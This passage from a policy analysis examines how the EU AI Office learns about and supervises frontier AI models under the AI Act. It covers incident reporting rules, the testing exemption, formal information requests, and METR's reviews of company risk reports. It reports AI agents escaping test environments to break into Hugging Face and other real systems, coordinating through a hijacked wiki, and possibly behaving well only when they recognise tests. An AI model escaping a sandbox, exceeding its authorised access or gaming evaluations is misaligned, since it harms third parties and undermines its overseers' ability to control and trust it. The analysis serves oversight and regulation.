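A company might also have to tell the AI Office about an unreleased model after a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports.

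Article 3(49) of the Act, which the website Agent Liability EU summarises, defines a serious incident by its consequences. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

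The Commission's draft guidance on how serious the harm must be, described by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), was written for the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems in Article 73. Model developers therefore have less help in judging borderline cases.

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the reporting deadline depends on the kind of harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company can't wait for proof if it has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm.

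| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the removal of a model's weights from the company's control | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

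The Act's definition does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. A signatory whose model causes a serious breach seems to have a clear commitment to report it, although it could argue that the Code sets a deadline only for breaches that also meet the Act's definition. A company that hasn't signed would first have to establish whether the breach led to one of the four harms in the Act.

The initial report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company also recommends what the authorities should do, if anything, and notes any information it doesn't yet have. It updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has noticed.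 The company must keep records for at least five years, so the Office can return to an old incident when a similar one occurs.

Companies don't have to report near misses separately. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that companies are still expected to track them under the Code, although the category doesn't appear in the Act. After a near miss, a signatory may have to reassess its Framework or update a Model Report. The Office may eventually learn about the near miss that way, but an unreleased model has no Model Report to update.

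Commitment 9 also applies "along the entire model lifecycle", so signatories have promised to report serious incidents during development. The Code says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases, although a report may still lead the Office to ask awkward questions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

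While OpenAI was internally testing its models' cybersecurity abilities, the models left the closed test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, emphasises that many copies of the models shared what they had found, so the usual picture of a single rogue agent is misleading.

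OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that it had not released. In a later technical report, which Andrš quotes, the company stated that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". GPT-5.6 Sol had a different legal status. DW reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, described GPT-5.6 Sol as a released product available in Europe.

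A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed the Commission of the break-in, and Anthropic of a similar incident, before either became public, according to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In Anthropic's case, one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office under the Act, though it is less clear when. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had a serious incident report from OpenAI, but Hennis writes that the Commission didn't say when the report arrived or which article required it. He thought the report was about a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over as a message board. But Euractiv says OpenAI did not report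 the wiki incident, so the Commission was probably referring to the Hugging Face hack.

Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI met the Code's deadline. OpenAI knew about its models' role by 21 July. If the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applied, the initial report was due by 26 July. An informal warning to the Commission before then would have been useful, but it might not have included everything required in an initial report.

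### Did OpenAI have to report it?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The research exemption only covers activities before a model goes on the market, so it shouldn't cover tests of a model already on sale. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it took part in the break-in, OpenAI had a duty to report the incident. If the next escape involves only an unreleased model, the company can argue that the exemption applies.

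Küsters, by contrast, thinks the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting rules because the exemption covers testing before release. MLex (2026) also describes the models as unreleased. The argument from GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker if the break-in began before the launch.

The Commission treats everything built on one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI's unreleased model came from the same run as a product already on sale, the Office could therefore treat it as another version of that product, and the exemption would no longer apply. Outsiders don't know which run the model came from, but the Office can ask OpenAI for that information.

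The seriousness of the harm is a separate question. According to Euractiv, OpenAI also filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent security researchers disclosed the incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest.

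Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. That seems plausible, but a narrow interpretation isn't necessarily wrong. Hennis couldn't easily fit the wiki takeover into any of the Act's four kinds of harm. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and filling a dormant website with agents' messages is far from serious damage to property. An incident can reveal a lot about a company's control over its models without doing enough harm to be reportable.

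### Does an escape end the exemption?

The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, and had to defend its right to send them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quoted an unnamed Commission official as saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase". The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says the Commission likens this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

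Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escapes during development. In his view, the law was not written with this problem in mind.

I think Scannell is right about the wording. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Both involve supplying something, and OpenAI didn't supply its research model to Hugging Face. An impact on the EU market doesn't end the exemption. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to want a rule based on market impact, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one.

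The Commission has other arguments that may work better. MLex notes that the exemption expressly excludes real-world testing, and a model that attacks a real company is no longer in a simulation. However, the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which seems to describe a planned trial rather than an accident.

The Office could also ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed, before the escape, the danger that GPT-5.6 Sol would break out of a test, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. It wouldn't have to show that the escape itself placed a model on the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research despite the exemption. The Office could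 pursue this much more easily for a model the company has released than for one it hasn't.

A fine for the break-in itself could also be challenged because the incident took place a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Failures that continued after that date would be easier to pursue. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts have been asking whether the Act needs updating to cover models in testing. An amendment would be a safer basis for future cases than arguing over whether an accident counts as a release.

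### What the Office would not see

The table shows whether a company would have to tell the Office about an event under three readings of the Act: Scannell's, the Commission official's and Pistillo's, in that order. The table assumes that the company hasn't signed the Code, like Meta, and that the model isn't on the market.

| Event | Testing is exempt until release | Testing is exempt until an escape affects the EU market | Duties start with internal use |
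|---|---|---|---|
| A model tries to leave a test environment and fails | No | No | No |
| An escaped model seriously harms a company with no link to the EU | No | No | Possibly, if staff were already using the model |
| An escaped model seriously harms a company with EU customers | No | Yes | Yes, if staff were already using the model |
| Staff start using a model above the compute threshold that the company won't release | No | Only if the use counts as placing it on the market | Yes |

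On Scannell's reading, the Office would depend on goodwill and press reports for everything that happens before release. In the earlier example, the model was released three and a half months after its main training run ended. During that time, the Office might know little more about a non-signatory's model than its approximate size. If the company kept the model for its own use, that could continue indefinitely. Pistillo mentions a common view among AI researchers that the models companies use internally are often their most capable ones, so the Office might know very little about some of the most capable models.

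The official's position would let the Office investigate an escape once it had done damage in the EU. It would not normally let the Office check beforehand whether an unreleased model's test environment was secure, or learn from failed escape attempts. A company also can't report an escape until it notices it and traces it to its own model. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the intrusion first, and in the RubyGems case, outside researchers published the story. Members of the Scientific Panel have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

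Under Pistillo's reading, the Office would see much more, including a Model Report from signatories when internal use begins. But if a company disagreed with this reading and stayed silent, the Office would still have to find out for itself that the model exists. Pistillo also accepts that testing before internal deployment is exempt. On this reading, whether the duties covered the model with the broadest role in the Hugging Face break-in would depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using it for their work or were still only testing it. The phrase "internal-only research model" suggests that they were using it, but doesn't prove it.

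## What has the AI Office received and done so far?

By early December 2026, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. There was no public sign that it had formally evaluated a model, ordered a company to do anything or fined anyone. The Commission has confirmed that developers sent it information during the first year but has not said how many notifications or Model Reports it has received.

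The last column of the table shows whether an event is confirmed or rests only on press reports.

| Date | What happened | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2025 | The first notifications were due | Set by the Act |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | The AI Office received information and held technical compliance dialogues | The Commission confirms it |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers began | Set by the Act |
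| 24 August 2026 | The Office sent its first formal requests for information | The Commission confirms the requests, and a lawyer for providers gives the exact date |
| 7 September 2026 | The Commission said it had a serious incident report from OpenAI | The Commission confirmed it to journalists |
| 9 October 2026 | News came out that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests | The commissioner said so in an interview |
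| November 2026 | The Commission asked both companies for additional information | Press report citing a Commission spokesperson |
| 4 December 2026 | The Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies | Press report citing unnamed people |
| 4 December 2026 | The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies | A spokesperson confirmed it to journalists |

### What arrived in the first year

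According to EUbusiness, in the year before enforcement began the Office planned to work closely with providers, especially those following the Code of Practice, to help them comply.

The European Commission has since summed up the year in one sentence, saying that the Office "received information" and held technical compliance dialogues. In the same statement, the Commission mentions notification as one of the providers' duties, but doesn't say how many providers had notified or mention Model Reports.

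No count of notifications or reports seems to be public anywhere else, including in parliamentary answers or replies to requests for access to documents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises two meetings in November 2026 where one might have expected a figure. On 16 November, the Office updated the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement work, and on 18 November the AI Board met. Neither summary includes a count.

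The Office must have received some documents. OpenAI, for example, has signed the Code, says it records its risk assessments in a Model Report, and released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The Office should therefore have at least one new or updated report from OpenAI.

The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its rules. If each of them started one or two new systemic-risk models in the first year, the Office would have received very roughly 5 to 30 notifications. It would have fewer Model Reports, because some providers haven't signed the Code and some of the models were probably still in training.

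The Commission presumably has an exact count, since it says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and would need a list of them to know this. Confidentiality is not a very convincing reason to withhold the total number of notifications, because it would reveal little about any company's plans.

### The list of systemic-risk models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, 16 months after the duties began, no such list appears to be public.

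The Act sets no date for the first version of the list, so the Commission hasn't missed a deadline. The Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes the list. That could justify leaving out a model still in training, since a company may not want competitors to know how large its next model will be. This reason seems weaker for models that anybody can already use. The Commission may be waiting until it has reviewed the compute threshold, because a higher threshold could take many models off the list, but it hasn't given this as a reason.

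Cornelißen notes that after the incidents of summer 2026, the Commission declined even to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

Without a list of systemic-risk models, a company that wants to heavily retrain an existing model and sell the result may have to use published estimates of training compute to work out whether the original is a systemic-risk model. The answer can affect whether the company takes on the systemic-risk duties. Outsiders also can't check whether a developer has failed to notify. With a list, journalists and competitors could ask why a well-known model was not on it.

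### How the Office used the dialogues

The Commission says the technical compliance dialogues were meant to improve how providers assess and reduce risk. It hasn't published minutes, a list of participants or an example of anything a company changed as a result.

Mätzler, who saw some of this supervision from the companies' side, calls the approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". That fits the Commission's description, but a firm that works for providers and has to deal with the Office regularly is not a neutral observer.

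In answers published a few months before its powers began, the Office said the dialogues would continue after that point and, if anything, intensify. It said it would use formal powers where talking was not enough. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* summarises these answers.

By August the Office had also prepared for enforcement by opening its channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The adviser is presumably Professor Abate, whose qualifications appear in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* and include a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences from the University of California, Berkeley.

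In August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some providers were not getting a formal request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. A company that entered the dialogues early could therefore avoid, or at least postpone, a formal request, which is backed by fines.

The informal contact continued in September, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Commission was discussing planned changes in "alignment and control techniques" with OpenAI and other leading developers. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developer intends, and control means limiting the damage if it doesn't.

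### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information", but he didn't find them simple.

That title probably comes from EU competition law, which lets the Commission either send a company a simple request that it may leave unanswered or adopt a formal decision that obliges it to reply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send another request if a company doesn't respond, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The wording of Article 101 seems stricter, since it allows a fine for failing to answer any request under Article 91. The Office may have chosen to give companies a second chance.

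Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview with Euractiv, published on 26 August. The questions about safety and security covered:

- how companies protect their models, both digitally and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- how much access companies give to outside evaluators
- what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how companies monitor the use of a model after releasing it

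Virkkunen described the requests again on 9 October, in her opening remarks to the Scientific Panel. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. She had spoken mainly about theft in August, but by October the break-in at Hugging Face and the similar incidents at Anthropic had made escapes the more pressing worry.

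A signatory of the Safety and Security chapter should already have told the Office much of this, because its Framework and Model Reports must cover security, outside evaluators and, at least in part, monitoring after release. The questions therefore make most sense for companies that hadn't signed, that weren't yet required to submit a Model Report, or whose documents weren't detailed enough.

The other requests were about copyright and transparency. Euractiv had reported that many of the required summaries of training content contained little information, and that some companies hadn't published one. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright.

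Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, also described two strands, one on safety and security and the other focused more on copyright and transparency. Cornelißen cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office.

The Office can request information without suspecting a breach, so its requests to these companies don't necessarily mean that it suspected one. However, Virkkunen did present them as a first step. In early September she wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

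### Which companies received a request

Most news reports say that more than 30 companies received a request, but they differ on what the figure counts. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* and *More than 30 AI companies were covered* use it for all recipients. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, links it only to the copyright questions.

Mätzler's account helps to reconcile them. He writes that providers of systemic-risk models received "additional questions" about Article 55, which suggests that the Office sent general questions to everyone on its list and extra ones to the developers of the most capable models. On this reading, more than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright, and some of them also had to answer questions about safety.

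The figure of more than 30 therefore best describes the copyright group. The total may be slightly larger, because a company with a good training summary might have received only the safety questions. Nobody has published the number of companies in the safety group, the group that matters for notifications and Model Reports. A headline about 30 companies under scrutiny exaggerates how many were answering questions about dangerous models.

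The Code had 22 signatories in September 2026, including xAI. Even if the Office wrote to all of them, at least nine recipients hadn't signed. The number is probably higher, since the Office says it mainly approached companies it wasn't already talking to.

The Commission didn't name any recipients at first. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, none replied immediately. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She apparently didn't name the companies or say whether the requests concerned safety, copyright or both.

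The Chinese recipients are important because no Chinese developer has signed the Code. Before receiving a formal request, some of them may never have had to explain their safety practices to the Office in any detail. If one doesn't reply, the Office will have to decide whether to fine a company that may have few staff or assets in Europe.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic probably received their requests later than most other companies. Virkkunen named both companies in an interview with the German news agency dpa, whose financial service reported it on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

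She might have been naming companies that received the August requests. But a month earlier, Regnier had refused to say whether either company had received one, saying only that the Commission was in close contact with both. Such contact would put them among the companies that the Office mostly left out in August. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both had handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office sent its requests because it found the documents insufficient. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, which would mean they went out in the first nine days of the month.

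Both companies had signed the Code and were talking to the Office regularly, but the Office still made formal demands. The informal dialogues and voluntary documents may have given it some information sooner than a formal request would have, but they did not give it everything it wanted.

A second round seems to have followed in November. In his newsletter of 24 November, Uuk summarises an article in Rapporteur, a news site, which reported that the Commission had asked both companies for "additional information". A spokesperson told Rapporteur what the Commission wanted to know:

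- how many incidents there had been
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor are true

The word "additional" suggests that these questions followed up on the October requests, so two rounds seem more likely than one. But they may be the October questions, with the press only learning the details later. Bloomberg's sources described the October requests in similar terms, saying they asked for more detail on the breaches and whether these had affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission hasn't said whether the later questions were a formal request under Article 91 or part of its informal contact with the companies.

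The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Office doubted it had a full list. It had good reason to, because it had learned in September that OpenAI had filed no report about its agents' activity on RubyGems. Regnier had already warned companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

The question about monitoring concerns information that signatories should already include in their Model Reports, so the Office either hadn't received it or wanted more than the reports contained.

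Virkkunen's other remarks in the October interview help explain the order of the Office's work. She said the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, but warned that terrorists might later get hold of very capable models or use them to develop biological weapons. She also saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products without enough testing. She added that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if the company itself says the system is very dangerous.

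### Where things stood in December 2026

There is no public sign that the Office has used its powers to evaluate a model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen's timeline. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and nothing suggests that it was formally evaluating the models for the Office. The Office would have to consult the AI Board about such an evaluation. Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November doesn't mention a consultation, although the Board could have dealt with it confidentially.

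The Scientific Panel doesn't appear to have issued a qualified alert either. In November, its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, discussed with the Board and the Advisory Forum how the three bodies could work together. The Panel had been in place for only about six months, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of an alert.

Three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) want the Office to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders, they called on it to follow up its requests with all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removing models from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them.

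On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Both statements can be true, because officials can prepare a case while they read the replies and still decide not to open proceedings.

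Some reports had already described the Commission as investigating the two companies in October. That is true in the ordinary sense, since it was questioning them about the incidents. Formal proceedings are a separate legal step that can end in a fine, but opening them would not mean the Commission had found a breach. Each company would be able to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, so a fine would probably be months away.

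When Stanciuc reported on the case on 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

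## Is the information good enough to base a decision on?

The documents are good enough for the AI Office to decide which models and companies to investigate. They are a much weaker basis for concluding that a model is safe, because each company writes about its own model and the Office can't check most of the facts just by reading.

How good the Office's information must be depends on the decision. Asking a company questions that turn out to be unnecessary wastes some staff time, but ordering a company to withdraw a model requires evidence that would convince a court.

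### Deciding whether to look closely at a coming model

A notification is useful mainly because the Office can learn about a model months before release, while the company can still change its plans for testing and safeguards.

A notification may contain nothing about what the model can do. Suppose two companies each notify the Commission of a model that will take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. One plans to train its model intensively on hacking exercises, and the other wants a good translator. If neither company disputes its model's classification, the two notifications could look almost identical, and the Office couldn't tell from them which model to examine first.

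The Commission learns most from companies that argue their model doesn't belong in the category, because they have to support that argument with capability forecasts. Asking every company for similar forecasts would provide most of the missing information. The Office can already ask for them informally or through a request for information.

If a company has signed the Code of Practice, its Framework helps the Office more than its notification does. If the company forecasts in its Framework that it will reach a higher cyber tier in the autumn, and then notifies the Commission of a large new model in the spring, the Office knows what to ask about. The Office has no such forecast from a company that hasn't signed.

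Compute is still a reasonable first filter, since larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Members of the Scientific Panel have warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews article. But the filter misses small models that have learned from large ones, so the Office has to rely on public test results and the Panel to identify them.

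### Deciding whether a release was justified

For this decision the Office needs the Model Report, above all the company's reasons for accepting the risks. Test scores alone would not show why the company thinks a score is low enough.

Anthropic's published Risk Reports give an idea of how useful such reasons can be. They are not Model Reports, and one of them can cover several models, including unreleased ones. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic bases its case about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) on eight numbered claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they can hide, and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. A critical reader can accept some of these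 claims, reject others and judge how much of the conclusion is still supported.

But the Office can't confirm the facts behind such claims just by reading them. Suppose a company reports that its testers tried 20 times to get past a filter and never succeeded. A filter that fails one time in ten would pass that test about 12% of the time (0.9^20). The result is even weaker evidence if the testers were unskilled or gave up quickly, and the Office mostly has to take the company's word for how hard they tried.

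Reports from outside evaluators fill part of this gap, although the company chooses the evaluators. To fill the rest, the Office would have to repeat the important tests itself or hire experts to do it.

The full report may also arrive too late for the Office to decide anything except whether to leave the model on the market. A draft a few weeks before launch would help a lot, and companies should often be able to provide one, since the Code suggests allowing several weeks for most evaluations.

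### What METR concluded from a company's own reports

No outside review of a Model Report appears to be public. The closest comparison is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, conducted with different amounts of access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the August report. This put them in roughly the position of an official who has just received an unredacted Model Report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods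 would detect a higher risk.

Some examples in the material that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the three reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for requiring companies to send the Office unredacted reports, because someone who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

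An official who reached the same conclusions would have little reason to act against the July models, but good reason to worry about later ones. If the main reason a model is safe is that it can't do much damage, that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

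In November, METR looked in more depth at the risk that AI will automate AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the private version of its August report and a lot of other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but it thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

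Comparing the public and private versions shows why the details matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

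An official would want to know that the estimate was 1.97 with considerable uncertainty, because that means the company doesn't really know whether the true value is above or below two. "Below two" alone makes the margin sound comfortable. Thresholds in Frameworks can create the same problem, so the Office should look at the range of each estimate as well as the company's conclusion.

In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their work.

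Two earlier reviews suggest that a company can be right about its models without proving it, and that questions from outside reviewers can improve a report. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this claim. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of the earlier report, and revised it in response to the review.

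All of these reviews concern one company that agreed to outside scrutiny. Reports from less willing companies could well be worse.

### Deciding whether to act after something changes

After a release, the Office depends on updated Model Reports and serious incident reports. Both are limited because a company can report only the problems it has noticed.

A company can easily miss incidents involving its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts of the company's models undergoing cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026.

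In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

If the Office had asked Anthropic in early August how many incidents there had been, the company could honestly have answered "three", because it had not yet found the fourth, which happened in January. No document it sent the Office between January and August could have covered that incident either. The company doesn't seem to have hidden anything. It found the incident because it was preparing records for an outsider, which suggests that the Office should sometimes ask for the underlying records as well as a summary.

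*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have now all reported such cases, so the Office has good reason to ask every developer of advanced models to search its records for similar incidents, instead of waiting for each one to come forward.

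According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents about their incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient. Neither the Commission nor the companies have published them, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies held back important facts or just hadn't finished investigating. Either way, the episode shows that the Office critically reviews what it receives and asks for more.

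Reports from victims, whistleblowers and independent researchers can partly fill the remaining gap. A victim can report an attack even if the developer hasn't noticed it. A model's failed attempts to escape inside a company are harder to learn about, because usually only the company's staff and the evaluators it works with could know of them. A duty to report near misses would help, if the Office kept the reports short enough that it wasn't overwhelmed by them.

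### Why the documents are worth having

The documents can be useful without proving that a model is safe, because they commit the company to a written account that the Office can test later. This defence of the Act is more modest and more convincing than the one EU officials give. They say the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026).

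Suppose a company writes in its Model Report that its monitoring detects serious misuse within an hour. Criminals then use the model for a week before the company notices. The Office knows which claim was wrong and can formally ask what evidence the company had for it. The company may be fined if its answer is false.

Without the reports, the Office would depend on what companies choose to publish, and the August Risk Report shows that a public version can leave out important evidence.

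Unlike METR in these reviews, the Office can also compare companies, because it receives reports from several of them about the same four kinds of risk. If most companies test whether their models can help with biological weapons by removing the safeguards and giving the models difficult tasks, and one relies on multiple-choice questions, the difference should stand out. The Office can then ask that company to explain its choice, and use the better reports as a guide to what is feasible.

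Companies can't easily object that the Code asks for things nobody does. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025) compared the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with companies' own documents, such as safety policies and model cards. For most of the measures, they found quotes from at least five companies describing a similar practice. They also listed the measures for which they found such quotes from fewer than three companies.

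The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, while the final Code has ten, and signatories must now give the Office more than they had published at the time. The quotes also showed only what companies said they did. An official with a Framework, a Model Report and the power to request records is much more likely to find out whether they do it.

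### Why the Office can't take them at face value

The main objection is that each company writes the case for its own product. It has promised not to release a model if it concludes that the risks are unacceptable, so reaching that conclusion may lose it a great deal of money. The company also decides how to run the tests, whom to invite as evaluators and, within the Code's limits, how much risk is acceptable.

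A company's report can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. For example, the company can give its testers two days when a serious attacker would take two months, or describe an estimate of 1.97 as "below two". The threat of a fine for false or misleading information deters invented results much better than it deters a long series of favourable judgments, each of which a reasonable person could defend.

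Commercial pressure makes such judgments more likely. Hamish Hobbs, who directs AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Soares that even staff at AI companies feel powerless to control the pace of change.

A company can also choose a weak policy and then follow it perfectly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, considers Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework a weaker alternative to the company's main safety policy and says it has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. If the Framework that Anthropic sends the Office is similar, Anthropic could comply with it fully and still leave an important risk uncontrolled.

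The Office could receive misleading information even if every company were honest. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the company may unknowingly report misleading results. More detailed reports don't solve this. Outside testers may not do much better unless they use different methods, since the model might recognise their tests too.

The order in which the Office receives the documents makes all this worse, because it has the least information when a release would be easiest to delay.

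A Model Report is still useful, despite these strong arguments against treating it as proof of safety. A company has little reason to invent bad news about its own model, so the Office can usually believe the weaknesses a company admits and act on them. It should be more careful with reassuring claims and check the ones the company's case most depends on.

### Who would check the claims

According to Uuk's summary, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued in an open letter of November 2026 that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures on compute use and evaluation results. They also want it to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

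Compute is easier to verify than test results, because an official can check the estimate against the company's chip records without access to the model. Experts verifying a test result need the same version of the model, the same tools and enough skill to judge whether the original testers missed something. Verifying test results matters more, because even an accurate compute figure is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

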